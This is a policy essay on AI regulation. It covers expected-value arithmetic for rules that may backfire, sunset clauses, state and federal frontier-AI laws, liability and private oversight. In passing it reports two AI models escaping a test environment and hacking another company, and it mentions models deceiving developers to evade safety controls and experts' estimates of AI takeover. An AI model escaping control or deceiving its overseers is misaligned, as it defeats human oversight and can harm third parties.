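| Risk without the rule | Works 30%, backfires 20% | Works 20%, backfires 30% |
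|---|---|---|
| 1% | +0.02% | −0.02% |
| 10% | +0.2% | −0.2% |
| 50% | +1% | −1% |

As with the simpler formula earlier, higher stakes shrink *c* but cannot rescue a rule for which *bs* is greater than *ar*.

The surgery analogy is strongest when the patient is almost certain to die. If *p* is 90%, a backfire can add at most 10 percentage points, while a success can remove far more. Suppose a rule has a 20% chance of cutting that risk by a fifth and a 30% chance of making catastrophe certain. On average, the possible success lowers the risk by 3.6 points and the possible backfire raises it by 3, so the rule is worth trying even though it is more likely to backfire than to work. If *p* is 10%, a backfire can add up to 90 points.

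Nobody has good figures for *a* and *b*, and the record of other dangerous industries is only a rough guide. Richard Ngo complained that he had seen hardly any writing on how regulatory capture might make AI riskier, although 1a3orn's stories had appeared the year before. Kokotajlo answered that he had often raised capture with Ngo, had probably called it the most likely outcome, and had seriously questioned whether his own work was helping. He also said he would campaign only for particular rules he thought likely to work, not for more AI regulation in general.

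### Adding despotism

The formula leaves out the possibility that a rule leads to permanent despotism. Let *d* be the chance that it does, and *v* how bad that would be compared with the catastrophe. The net gain is then

*p*(*ar* − *bs*) − *c* − *dv*

The risk of despotism needs its own term because it does not depend on *p*. A government that watches every large computer is equally dangerous whether the risk from AI is 1% or 50%. If despotism is as bad as extinction (*v* = 1), a 1 in 500 chance of it cancels the 0.2% gain in the first example. At a *p* of 1%, a 1 in 5,000 chance is enough to cancel the gain. One commenter thought extinction would be better than a stagnant totalitarian state, which would put *v* above 1. Anyone who already counts despotism as a catastrophe in *p* and *s*, as Ngo seems to, should leave out the extra term.

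The value of *d* varies greatly from policy to policy. Broughel calls a global totalitarian regime an existential threat in itself, and has in mind proposals for worldwide surveillance. Kokotajlo expects some kinds of AI regulation to make totalitarianism less likely, which would make *d* negative. His proposal that companies publish what their internal systems can do is a plausible example, because secrecy helps a would-be despot.

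### Gambling in despair

Ngo distrusts arguments for trying something terrible because the alternative is even worse. He quotes the AI safety researcher Scott Garrabrant, who advised people who think everything is doomed to "try not to mess anything up". Garrabrant reasoned that if they are right, we will probably lose whatever they do, so our best hope is that they are wrong, and in that case we don't want them to have taken huge risks.

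Suppose a pessimist thinks there is an 80% chance that the risk of catastrophe is 99%, and a 20% chance that it is only 10%. A drastic measure would lower the risk from 99% to 97% in the first case, but raise it from 10% to 20% in the second. Weighted by those chances, the measure removes 1.6 percentage points of risk and adds 2, so she should reject it even though she thinks it would probably help.

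The result changes if the measure is more effective. If it lowered the risk from 99% to 90%, it would remove 7.2 points on average and still add only 2. Garrabrant's advice is therefore a good reason to reject desperate measures that would barely help, but a weak reason to reject measures that would help a lot. Kokotajlo similarly objected that a general ban on such gambles would also rule out surgery. He had said that regulation often goes badly, not that it is terrible.

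Garrabrant was also warning about unilateral action. A law needs votes from people with different views about the risk, which gives some protection against one group's mistake, though less to foreigners, who have no vote. Another commenter, Seth Herd, wrote that many readers of the forum thought the situation so desperate that "merely rolling the dice to change anything would make sense". Herd disagreed and worried that regulation might hand the lead in AI to developers who care less about the risks. The formula doesn't support rolling the dice either, since a random change is as likely to hurt as to help.

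### A year's deaths

The ordinary cost *c* is not always negligible. Matthew Barnett, another commenter, argued that delaying AI could kill people now alive by postponing the medicines it might produce. About 0.7% of the world's population died each year before the COVID-19 pandemic. If advanced AI would have prevented all these deaths, a one-year pause would have to reduce the risk of catastrophe by more than 0.7 percentage points to be worthwhile. If AI would have prevented only half of them, the pause would have to reduce the risk by more than 0.35 points.

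The rule in the first example fails this test because it gains only 0.2%. When *p* is 10%, *ar* − *bs* would have to exceed 0.07, which is more than three times its value in that example. The same rule would pass if *p* were 50%.

Kokotajlo accepted 0.7% as the threshold to exceed for people who mostly want to help those now alive. He guessed that a one-year pause around the arrival of AGI would improve the odds by at least ten percentage points and provide about half the benefit of a ten-year pause. Barnett replied that his own estimate of the total risk was not much above 10%, so hardly any measure could improve the odds that much. He thought a pause might exceed the 0.7% threshold, but doubted the explanations people had given of how it would make AI safer. A third commenter pointed out that the relevant figure is the risk if somebody builds AGI. If Barnett's 10% included an even chance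 that nobody would, the risk from building it would be 20%.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, used the surgery analogy in the opposite way from Kokotajlo. In his version, the disease is ageing and ordinary death, and the operation is building superintelligence. He assumed that people have 40 years left on average and would have 1,400 if superintelligence went well. Launching it immediately would then be better than never launching it if the chance that it killed everyone was below about 97%.

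Few people propose never building it, so Bostrom also worked out how long to wait while safety research reduces the risk. Let *m*₀ be the yearly chance of dying now (1 in 40 in his model), *m*₁ the chance after a successful launch (1 in 1,400), and *g* the fraction by which the risk from a launch falls each year. With *k* = −ln(1 − *g*), the wait that gives people now alive the most expected years of life is

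*t* = (1/*k*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *k*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

If the part in square brackets is 1 or less, waiting does not help. The table applies the formula to some possible values.

| Risk if launched now | Risk falls 5% a year | Risk falls 20% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | No wait | 5 weeks | 1.6 years |
| 20% | No wait | 3.2 years | 2.6 years |
| 50% | 8.8 years | 7.3 years | 3.9 years |
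| 80% | 18 years | 9.4 years | 4.6 years |

Even people who ignore future generations should therefore want to wait several years if the risk is 50%. Someone who counts future generations would accept a longer wait, because extinction would prevent all of them from living. Bostrom left future generations out of his analysis, and Haggstrom, in *full speed ahead*, called the resulting case for speed "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom says that his analysis does not support any particular policy. His rough advice is to move quickly towards AGI and then perhaps pause briefly before using it fully, when researchers can test the actual system. Kokotajlo wanted similar timing.

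### Pascal's mugging

Broughel objects instead that people use extreme stakes to shut down debate, by arguing that any sacrifice is justified if it reduces even the remotest chance of human extinction. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, after a story in which an unarmed mugger promises Pascal an enormous reward for his wallet. If the promised reward is large enough, even a tiny chance that the mugger is honest seems to justify handing the wallet over.

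A weakness of the formula is that when the stakes are vast, *c* is almost zero, so any rule with *ar* slightly above *bs* looks worthwhile, even if *p* is one in a billion. But nobody can tell whether a rule slightly reduces or slightly increases a one-in-a-billion danger. An equally speculative story about the rule backfiring would justify any sacrifice to prevent the rule.

Broughel asks for evidence that the problem exists and that the proposed solution would work. He allows strict rules where a danger is fairly likely, devastating and irreversible, as with software that would make it easy to produce dangerous pathogens. His argument that markets and resilience should be the default is weaker. He lists eight scenarios and finds resilience clearly better in four and prevention clearly better in none. But in those four, AGI is impossible or harmless, or prevention can't succeed, and counting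 the scenarios doesn't show how likely they are.

Some people working on AI now give risk estimates far too high to count as Pascal's mugging. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, who had joined the OpenAI Foundation's board that September but was speaking as a private citizen, said the chance of an AI takeover within a year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" (Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*). He thought the chance would be significantly higher if developers proceeded at full speed without precautions. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) reports his estimate of nearly 50% over three years if the companies take no proactive steps.

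Christiano uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing their own goals are in charge and people cannot stop them, according to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026). He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die, but his figure is not an estimate of extinction. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). He considered the current risks low (Maxwell, 2026, *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*).

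Christiano's and Hubinger's estimates are personal judgements, and people who fear a catastrophe are more likely to choose alignment research as a career. The true risk could be a tenth of what they think, but even 1% is too high to dismiss as Pascal's mugging. Broughel's second demand, for proof that the solution works, is harder to meet, because Christiano and Hubinger were estimating the risk, and a high risk is no evidence that a particular law would reduce it.

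### Rules that can be undone

A rule that lawmakers can repeal is less risky than a permanent one. The unfavourable rule described earlier has a 20% chance of cutting a 10% risk by a fifth and a 30% chance of raising it by a fifth. If the rule is permanent, it loses 0.2% before costs. Now suppose the danger is spread evenly over ten years, and lawmakers repeal the rule after two years if it backfires but keep it if it works. A backfire then does only a fifth of the harm, so *bs* falls from 0.06 to 0.012 while *ar* stays at 0.04, and the rule gains 0.28% before costs.

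The case for trying regulation that may fail depends on lawmakers noticing if it backfires and acting on it. They can't observe a risk rising from 10% to 12%, though they might see signs of it, such as researchers moving abroad. They may also keep a bad rule because somebody profits from it. A reporting duty is fairly easy to repeal and does limited damage in the meantime. A government monopoly on advanced AI would be much harder to undo, because the officials who would have to give it up would also control the technology.

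Pauses vary in the same way. Bostrom prefers a pause in which the leading developer uses up its lead on extra precautions, because such a pause ends automatically when a competitor catches up, but leads are currently only a few months. A government moratorium can last longer than it should, especially if it comes from a mass movement against superintelligence rather than a technical judgement. A strictly enforced worldwide ban is the most likely to become permanent, since AI development could not continue anywhere. If chips and algorithms keep improving during a pause, AI could also advance in a sudden and more dangerous jump when it ends.

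Doing nothing can also have irreversible consequences. Christiano wants AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft, which he thinks would take months, possibly six to twelve (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). The companies could resume the work later but could not take back a stolen algorithm. By Barnett's test, a six-month delay to all of AI's medical benefits would be justified only if it cut the risk by more than 0.35 percentage points, for example from 10% to below 9.65%. The required reduction is probably smaller, since companies could still use their existing models for medical research. Christiano was asking for a voluntary halt. A law requiring one could backfire in ways that a voluntary halt would not, particularly if officials kept the power to stop research after the companies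 had fixed their security.

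## Can AI laws be written to resist capture and mission creep?

Legislators who let officials stop AI research can add a sunset clause, which ends the law or agency on a set date unless the legislature renews it. They can also limit the regulator to a closed list of harms, make companies publish information instead of seeking approval, exempt small firms, and control who staffs and funds the regulator.

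### Laws with an end date

Sunset clauses are mainly a defence against mission creep and the ratchet effect. They make a law lapse, rather than continue, when politicians disagree about keeping it. Suppose the House, the Senate and the president each have a 70% chance of recognising that a law has gone bad, and decide independently. Repealing a permanent law takes all three, so the chance is 0.7³, or about 34%. If the law has an end date, any one of them can end it by refusing to renew it, and the chance rises to 97%. The same arithmetic makes good laws harder to keep. If each of the three has a 70% chance of wanting to keep a good law, it survives 97% of the time when it is permanent and 34% of the time when it needs renewal.

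American states have the longest experience with sunset laws. Colorado passed the first general one in 1976, and 36 states had one by the early 1980s. Common Cause, a campaign group that had promoted the idea, reported in 1982 that legislatures had ended nearly one in five of the roughly 1,500 agencies reviewed. Many of the agencies ended were small or inactive boards. By 1990 about a dozen states had repealed or suspended their sunset laws, partly because the reviews took so much time and money. Texas kept its law. Since 1977 it has abolished about 40 agencies and merged about 50 more, but most of the agencies it reviewed survived.

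Sunset reviews have achieved least where capture is most likely. In 2015 the economists Robert Thornton and Edward Timmons found only eight cases in forty years in which a state had stopped licensing an occupation. Alabama let its barber licensing lapse in 1983 and brought it back in 2013. Barbers have much more reason than their customers to keep track of when a licensing law is up for renewal.

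The Patriot Act, which Congress passed weeks after the September 11 attacks, is the best-known federal example. Sixteen of its surveillance provisions were due to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 Congress made fourteen of them permanent. It kept an end date for Section 215, which let investigators demand business records, but renewed the section in 2006, 2009, 2010, 2011, 2015 and 2019. For years many members didn't know that the National Security Agency was using it to collect the phone records of most Americans. The end date proved useful after Edward Snowden revealed this in 2013, because supporters of the section needed a new law by June 2015 and Congress ended the bulk collection as part of the deal. Section 215 lapsed in March 2020, more than eighteen years after Congress created it.

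Renewal dates also give lobbyists repeated business. Congress introduced a temporary tax credit for research in 1981 and extended it more than a dozen times before making it permanent in 2015. The legal scholar Rebecca Kysar has argued that temporary tax breaks let politicians repeatedly collect donations from the same companies. Politicians can also use a useful agency's end date as leverage. In 2017 the leader of the Texas Senate held up a bill that would keep the state's medical board running, to force a special session on unrelated matters, including which toilets transgender people could use.

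The effect of an end date in an AI law depends largely on who would be lobbying when it arrived. If a duty to publish safety plans were about to expire, companies would only have to block its renewal, while safety advocates would have to win the whole argument again, perhaps after years without an accident. Officials who wanted to keep an expiring power to inspect or stop models would have to justify it. End dates therefore suit government powers better than company duties, though officials often get their powers renewed, as they did under the Patriot Act.

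Sunset clauses also suit laws that favour industry. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the Great American AI Act would override state laws on AI model development for only three years. Companies that wanted to keep the override would then have to go back to Congress, which could ask for something in exchange.

### A closed list of harms

A narrow mandate is a more direct defence against mission creep. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the state's frontier AI law, shows how lawmakers can write one. A "catastrophic risk" has to involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

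- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- escaped the control of its developer or user.

New York and Illinois copied this list, and courts do enforce wording this tight. In 1958 Congress banned any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals. The Environmental Protection Agency later tried to allow pesticide traces in processed food where the risk was negligible, but in 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the law made no such exception. The tight wording also meant that as laboratories became able to detect far smaller traces than in 1958, the ban covered more and more substances that posed little danger. Congress removed pesticides from it in 1996.

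A narrow mandate can also leave out a serious harm. The FDA claimed authority over cigarettes in 1996, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that Congress had never given it any. Congress granted that authority in 2009. In the meantime, smoking was killing more than 400,000 Americans a year, although nobody knows how many of those deaths the FDA would have prevented.

California's list has gaps of this sort. Ten thousand small frauds by the same model would not count, because the damage must come from a single incident. A stock market crash would not count either, because the law excludes losses in share value. All three state laws also exclude lawful activity by the federal government, so they do not restrict the military and police uses that worry Tabarrok.

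California's definition of a reportable incident is even narrower. A developer has to report a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. When two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and hacked another company, nobody died and the damage was far below $1 billion. The episode would therefore be reportable only under another heading, such as a model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls. The July 2026 version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* has a similar list of catastrophic harms but would make any loss of control reportable. This sensibly combines a narrow mandate with early warning, because officials would hear about more incidents than they could punish.

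### Publishing instead of judging

A disclosure law leaves less to capture than a licensing system does, and the public can use the published information to check the officials.

The evidence that disclosure changes behaviour is mixed. In 1986 Congress made American factories report how much of certain toxic chemicals they released, and reported releases fell by almost half between 1988 and 1999. But factories had to report only if they used more than a set amount of a chemical, and the economist Lori Bennear estimated that up to 40% of the apparent decline in Massachusetts came from factories dropping below that amount and no longer reporting. The evidence for restaurant hygiene grades in Los Angeles has also weakened. Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie found in 2003 that hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by about 20% after restaurants had to display their grades, but in 2019 Daniel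 Ho and colleagues traced the apparent effect to a salmonella outbreak that had raised the earlier figures.

AI disclosures are less useful to the public than either of these. A diner can avoid a restaurant with a C in the window, but an AI model might kill people who never bought it, and they can't protect themselves by choosing another product. The information is also harder to compare. California requires reports on new models to include the release date, the languages the model supports and, for the largest developers, summaries of their risk assessments. Each company chooses its own methods and danger levels, so two reports could use the same words for very different tests.

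These laws bind large developers mainly by making them follow their own published plans. A company can therefore reduce its legal risk by promising less, and it can later weaken its plan if it publishes a justification within 30 days. New York tried to make vague plans harder to write. California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each subject, whereas the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a description "in detail" of how the developer "handles" it. The stricter wording may matter in court, but a detailed plan can still be a bad one. According to ARI, safety groups told the Senate in September 2026 that transparency would keep falling short without binding federal standards.

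Employees can tell officials when a published report is false. California and Illinois give special protection to employees who report serious dangers or violations, but only if their jobs involve managing these risks. In California, these employees can sue over retaliation and recover legal fees, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. New York's act has no whistleblower section.

### Sparing small companies

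Exemptions spare small companies the fixed costs that hurt them most, but they can also discourage growth. French labour law imposes many extra duties on companies with 50 or more employees, and Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen found a striking number of companies with 49, presumably because some had chosen to stay below the threshold.

The revenue exemption in the state AI laws is larger than it first appears. Frontier developers with less than $500 million in revenue do not need a safety plan. They must still publish basic facts about their models and report serious incidents, but none of the three states fines them for breaking these rules.

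Suppose a start-up has raised $3 billion from investors, has no customers, and trains one of the most capable models in the world. In all three states, it would be exempt from both the safety plan and the fines. It would also be exempt from the main duties in the July FRONTIER Act, which apply only if a company has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years and had revenue above $50 million. The spending test that Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed has no revenue condition, so it would cover this company.

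The FRONTIER text would let officials raise its thresholds but never lower them. This strongly protects against mission creep, since officials could not extend the law to smaller firms. But if falling costs put dangerous abilities within reach of those firms, only Congress could extend the law to cover them. California's legislature acknowledged the same problem in SB 53, finding that models from smaller companies may pose a catastrophic risk in future and that a further law may then be necessary. The state's technology department must recommend changes to the definitions every year, but only the legislature can make them.

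### Who works for the regulator, and who pays?

*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), edited by Daniel Carpenter and David Moss of Harvard University, is the leading academic argument for repairing captured agencies. Carpenter and Moss thought scholars diagnosed capture too easily. Under their test, a critic must say what the public interest required, show that policy moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted, and show that the industry sought this shift and plausibly caused it.

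They also distinguished strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than having no regulation, from weak capture, which only reduces the benefit of regulation. If a perfect AI regulator would prevent 100 deaths a year and lobbying cuts this to 60, the capture is weak, and abolishing the regulator would lead to 60 more deaths a year. Stigler's readers often use evidence of weak capture to support a conclusion that requires strong capture.

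One remedy the book discusses is to pay someone to argue for the public. Many states have an official advocate who represents consumers when an electricity company asks to raise its prices. Adam Fremeth, Guy Holburn and Pablo Spiller found that regulators allowed these companies lower profits in states with an advocate. An advocate addresses Olson's problem because households no longer have to organise themselves. None of the three state AI laws creates such a post, but an advocate could read the incident reports and internal risk assessments that those laws keep out of public records, and object when officials ignored them.

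A second supervisor may work even better. Some American banks have federal and state examiners who take turns on a fixed schedule, so researchers can compare how the two treat the same bank. Sumit Agarwal and colleagues found in 2014 that federal examiners lowered a bank's rating about twice as often as state examiners did. Since neither the bank nor the examiners chose the timing, this is unusually good evidence that some regulators are softer than others. It also suggests that alternating supervisors could discourage leniency, because a lenient examiner knows that a stricter one will see the same books next year.

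The evidence for restricting regulators from later taking industry jobs is less consistent. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that American patent examiners granted more patents to the law firms that later hired them. But Ed deHaan and colleagues found that government lawyers who went on to defend companies accused of financial fraud had mostly been tougher enforcers beforehand, perhaps because toughness demonstrated their skill. For an AI regulator, a long ban on industry jobs would also deter the people it most needs to hire, who could earn far more at a frontier company. A short ban on working for any company the official personally examined would deter fewer of them.

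Money matters as much as staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that a mandatory check before release is only as strong as the testing agency's capacity to carry it out. New York and Illinois will charge large developers the cost of administering their laws, which protects the regulator if the legislature loses interest. But this also weakens a useful restraint, because legislators have less reason to question an agency's costs when somebody else pays them. That makes it easier for bureau heads to expand their budgets, which Niskanen's model assumes they want to do.

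Fees do the most damage when companies can choose whom to pay. American banks could once pick among several federal regulators, and the mortgage lender Countrywide moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision in 2007, shortly before it nearly collapsed. Congress abolished that office after the financial crisis. AI developers can avoid New York's regulator only by leaving the state's market. Conditions attached to fees can also cause trouble. The FDA accepted review deadlines in return for the fees that drug companies began paying in 1992. Carpenter and colleagues reported in 2008 that medicines approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems than others, though the FDA disputed their data.

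### The texts as of December 2026

The three state laws share most of their wording. They differ mainly in how much they let officials decide and whether anyone has to check the developer.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers using more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue | The same | The same |
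| Main duties | Publish a safety plan and follow it, report on new models, report serious incidents within 15 days | As in California, but with 72 hours for incidents, plus a statement of ownership every two years | As in New York, but with a yearly statement, plus a yearly outside audit from 2028 |
| Officials' discretion | Small: they recommend new definitions to the legislature | Larger: they write rules and may consider extra reporting duties | Small: they decide which federal rules count as equivalent |
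| Who pays for enforcement | The state | Large developers | Large developers |
| Expiry | None | None | None |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | The same as New York |

A California Assembly committee analysis described SB 53 as "very light-touch", and the law gives officials few ways to add to its requirements. New York's RAISE Act leaves more room for expansion. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that its first version would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended act is more specific about companies' duties, but it also creates an office in the state's financial regulator with power to make rules. That office may consider any further reporting that serves "safety and transparency",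 so it could ask for much more information without returning to the legislature, though it could not ban a model.

New York and Illinois also forbid a large developer to operate a frontier model in the state without filing a statement and paying its share of the costs. This resembles a licence, but officials cannot refuse a complete statement, and the fine for not filing is only $1,000 a day. A later legislature could turn it into a real licence by adding one sentence that lets officials refuse.

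The federal proposals vary much more than the state laws.

| Proposal | Main duties | What officials may decide | How officials can stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Safety plan and yearly audit; the largest developers also hire a licensed verifier | Minimum contents of plans, and who may be a verifier | Emergency order if a catastrophe is imminent |
| MONITOR Act | Approval before release, with independent verification | Whether to approve each model | Refuse approval |
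| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Meet government safety standards and admit government evaluators | The standards, and limits on how fast capabilities grow | Block the release, or order an emergency halt |
| Anthropic's leaked draft | Hire evaluators, who certify themselves | Very little | Persuade a federal court |

The July FRONTIER Act would allow fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). A company that went without a required plan for a year could owe $365 million, whereas California's limit for a single violation is $1 million. State attorneys general could also choose to receive the reports and enforce the law, adding a second supervisor. According to the bill tracker BillTrack50, this version would also have overridden state laws on risk reporting and audits.

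Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act, and Jay Obernolte, the Republican who led the original, has not formally joined the new version. Hashim and colleagues report that the new version sets no binding federal safety standards and, like the MONITOR and SAFE AI bills, leaves stronger state laws in place. They describe MONITOR as formalising what the Trump administration already does. If so, a licensing statute might reduce official discretion by replacing informal pressure with written conditions that a company could enforce in court.

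SAFE AI would give officials the widest powers. They could set safety standards, limit the inputs to frontier development, and require a specified level of human oversight, which would in effect let them ban fully automated AI research. The draft would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against other people.

Anthropic's draft is at the other extreme. Hashim reports that a judge would decide every question about blocking a model "without deference" to officials or evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking it might harm the developer, its users and the public. The draft does not require the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

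### Dangers that nobody listed

Any limit that stops officials from abusing a power also stops them from using it well in a case the drafters did not foresee. The cost depends on how likely such a case is and how long the legislature takes to respond. Suppose a law lists the only dangers officials may act on. Each year there is a 10% chance that a danger outside the list emerges, it does $5 billion of damage a year until somebody acts, and the legislature needs two years to amend the law. The list costs 0.1 × 2 × $5 billion, or $1 billion a year on average. It is worth having if it prevents more than that in abuse and wasted effort. If the unforeseen danger could cause extinction, no plausible saving would justify a two-year delay.

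Some people hope to avoid the problem by letting private bodies handle the flexible parts of a law. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praises the FRONTIER Act for licensing verifiers instead of writing detailed technical standards into law. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, an organisation that promotes such verifiers, said in a statement published by Capitol Releases that writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place won't work". But this approach still leaves discretion with the verifiers and the official who licenses them. The July text defines acceptable safety as a level at which a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two honest verifiers could reach opposite conclusions about the same model, and the official could favour the one whose conclusions she preferred.

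Drug law offers a compromise. Since 1984, American officials have been able to ban a new drug temporarily while they study it, without waiting for Congress. An AI law could similarly let officials add a harm to the list for six months, after which the addition would expire unless the legislature confirmed it. In the example, if officials took three months to act and the legislature then confirmed the addition, the average cost of the closed list would fall from $1 billion a year to $125 million a year.

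However, temporary additions tend to stay. In 2018 officials used this power against a whole family of drugs related to fentanyl. Congress repeatedly extended the ban and made it permanent in 2025. That may well have been the right decision, but Higgs would have predicted it.

Leaving the states free to act also protects against rigid drafting. If Congress writes a narrow law and misses something, California can deal with it, though the rules will be less uniform. Anthropic's draft would have been both narrow and hard to supplement. Officials could never have set standards for evaluators or models, and states could not have suspended a model because of catastrophic risk, so only Congress could have strengthened the rules. SAFE AI has the opposite weakness. It would let officials respond to almost any danger from a frontier model, but an administration could use the same powers to punish a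 company.

### Which tools have evidence behind them?

Outside checks on the regulator have the best evidence. The bank study comes close to an experiment, and the research on consumer advocates supports the same conclusion. Unlike closed lists and one-way thresholds, both kinds of check also leave the regulator free to act on an unforeseen danger. But a second supervisor would be expensive, since it needs experts who are already scarce, and both supervisors might defer to the same companies.

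Sunset clauses have a long but disappointing record against capture, because the people who profit from a rule defend it when it comes up for renewal. They have worked better at forcing debate about secretive government powers, so the strongest case for using them in AI law is for emergency orders and temporary additions to a list of harms. A useful power could still lapse because of deadlock, but a legislature could reduce that risk by guaranteeing a vote before the end date.

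Closed lists and exemptions reliably limit whom officials can regulate and for what. They benefit the public only if the danger stays within the limits the drafters set, which is unlikely for a technology that changes this quickly. Disclosure is cheap and hard to abuse, but the studies of factories and restaurants are only modest evidence that it would make AI safer by itself. California must publish its first anonymised summary of serious incidents in 2027, but so few events meet the state's definition that the summary could be empty even after a bad year.

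## Can private oversight, liability or insurance replace a regulator?

Critics who distrust any kind of AI regulator still have to explain what would make developers careful, and their oldest answer is lawsuits. Tort liability is the duty to compensate people one has wrongfully injured. Ball calls it America's default way of governing frontier AI, because courts can apply it without an AI law. He thinks it is poorly suited to that purpose and would replace part of it with private inspectors.

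### Lawsuits and premiums as prices

Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion of damage this year. A developer that would have to pay for the damage faces an expected bill of $100 million, so it should be willing to spend $30 million on a safeguard that halves the chance. The government doesn't have to know which safeguard works best. Insurance turns the expected bill into a premium the developer pays every year. An insurer that charges a careless developer $100 million a year and a careful one $50 million rewards care before any accident happens, and it has its own money at stake when it judges how careful a developer is.

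Liability can't take more from a company than it is worth, so a company worth $1 trillion that risks causing $100 trillion of harm, roughly a year of the world's economic output, can lose at most 1% of that sum. Compulsory insurance would raise this limit only a little, because the world's reinsurers, which insure other insurers, had about $700 billion in total capital at the end of 2024. If the harm were human extinction, no courts or insurers would be left to handle claims.

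The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed a way around the ceiling. If a small accident shows that a developer was also risking an uninsurable catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages for the catastrophe that didn't happen. Suppose careless conduct creates a 1 in 100,000 chance of $100 trillion in harm, an expected loss of $1 billion, and a 1 in 100 chance of a minor accident of the same kind. Damages of $100 billion after the minor accident would make the developer's expected liability equal to that expected loss, and a company worth $1 trillion could pay them. But the proposal works only if smaller accidents usually precede catastrophes, and a jury would have to estimate a risk that experts can't agree about. If the jury put the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 instead, the damages would be $1 trillion.

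Ball objects mainly to making developers pay when customers misuse a model. Nobody can sue the telephone company because a fraudster made a call, and he thinks AI will be just as basic to everything people do. Victims also tend to sue whoever has the most money. Manus, a Chinese AI agent, ran partly on an Anthropic model, so someone harmed by a Manus customer would probably sue Anthropic, however little it had contributed. Only about half the money from American tort cases reaches the victims. Unpredictable liability can also drive insurers away, as it did in the 1980s, when vaccine makers, aeroplane makers and some towns struggled to find cover.

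Something similar may be starting with AI. The R Street Institute reports that many insurers now offer or are developing policies for AI risks, but in 2025 several large American insurers asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI from their ordinary business policies.

### Protection in exchange for inspection

Ball's scheme offers developers relief from some of these lawsuits if they accept private oversight.

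1. A legislature creates a commission to license private oversight bodies that have the necessary expertise and are independent of the industry.
2. Each body publishes standards for safety and security. Developers decide whether to join one, and which.
3. The body audits its developers every year and certifies those that meet its standards.
4. A certified developer gets a safe harbour, meaning that nobody can sue it in tort for harm that users cause by misusing its models.
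5. The developer loses the safe harbour if it behaves recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence, or if the body withdraws its certificate.
6. The commission audits the private bodies in turn, and can revoke the licence of one that neglects its work.

Developers would still be liable for harm they themselves cause, for example if a model escaped during a test and defrauded people. Ball would also deny the commission broad power to make rules, so the teachers and doctors whose lobbying he fears would have less to ask it for.

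Developers might all choose the most lenient private oversight body. To deter this, all clients of a body that loses its licence would lose the safe harbour, even those that had done nothing wrong. Suppose a lenient body saves each client $20 million a year, and losing the safe harbour would cost a client $500 million. If the client expects a 2% chance of revocation each year, the expected cost is $10 million and it chooses the lenient body. At 5%, the expected cost is $25 million and it chooses a stricter one. The safeguard therefore depends on the commission being willing to expose several of the country's most important companies to lawsuits at once. It also fails if those companies can get a new certificate from a rival body within a month.

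Joining a private oversight scheme is voluntary, and the companies with the least to lose from lawsuits have the least reason to join. A start-up worth $1 billion could skip the audits and build a model as dangerous as one from a company worth $1 trillion.

The safe harbour also removes liability where it works best. A large developer can easily pay the damages from a $50 million fraud, so the threat of a lawsuit deters it properly. Ball suggests a variant that gives full protection only for incidents below a limit, such as $500 million in property damage. Above that limit, courts would presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. This seems better than full protection for all incidents, because it keeps some deterrence for harms that are very large but that a company could still pay for.

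### Regulatory markets

The scheme comes mainly from the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark of Anthropic, who proposed "regulatory markets" in 2019. Hadfield (2026) explains in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* that the government would choose an outcome, such as that no model should make it easier for terrorists to develop a biological weapon than existing tools do. Competing private regulators would work out how to test for this. Every developer would have to hire one of them or face penalties, so Ball's start-up could no longer escape oversight.

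Nobody yet knows how to test frontier models well. Hadfield wants private regulators mainly because she expects investors to pay for better methods if somebody can sell them, rather than because she distrusts officials. The government would then only have to check results, which is easier than prescribing methods.

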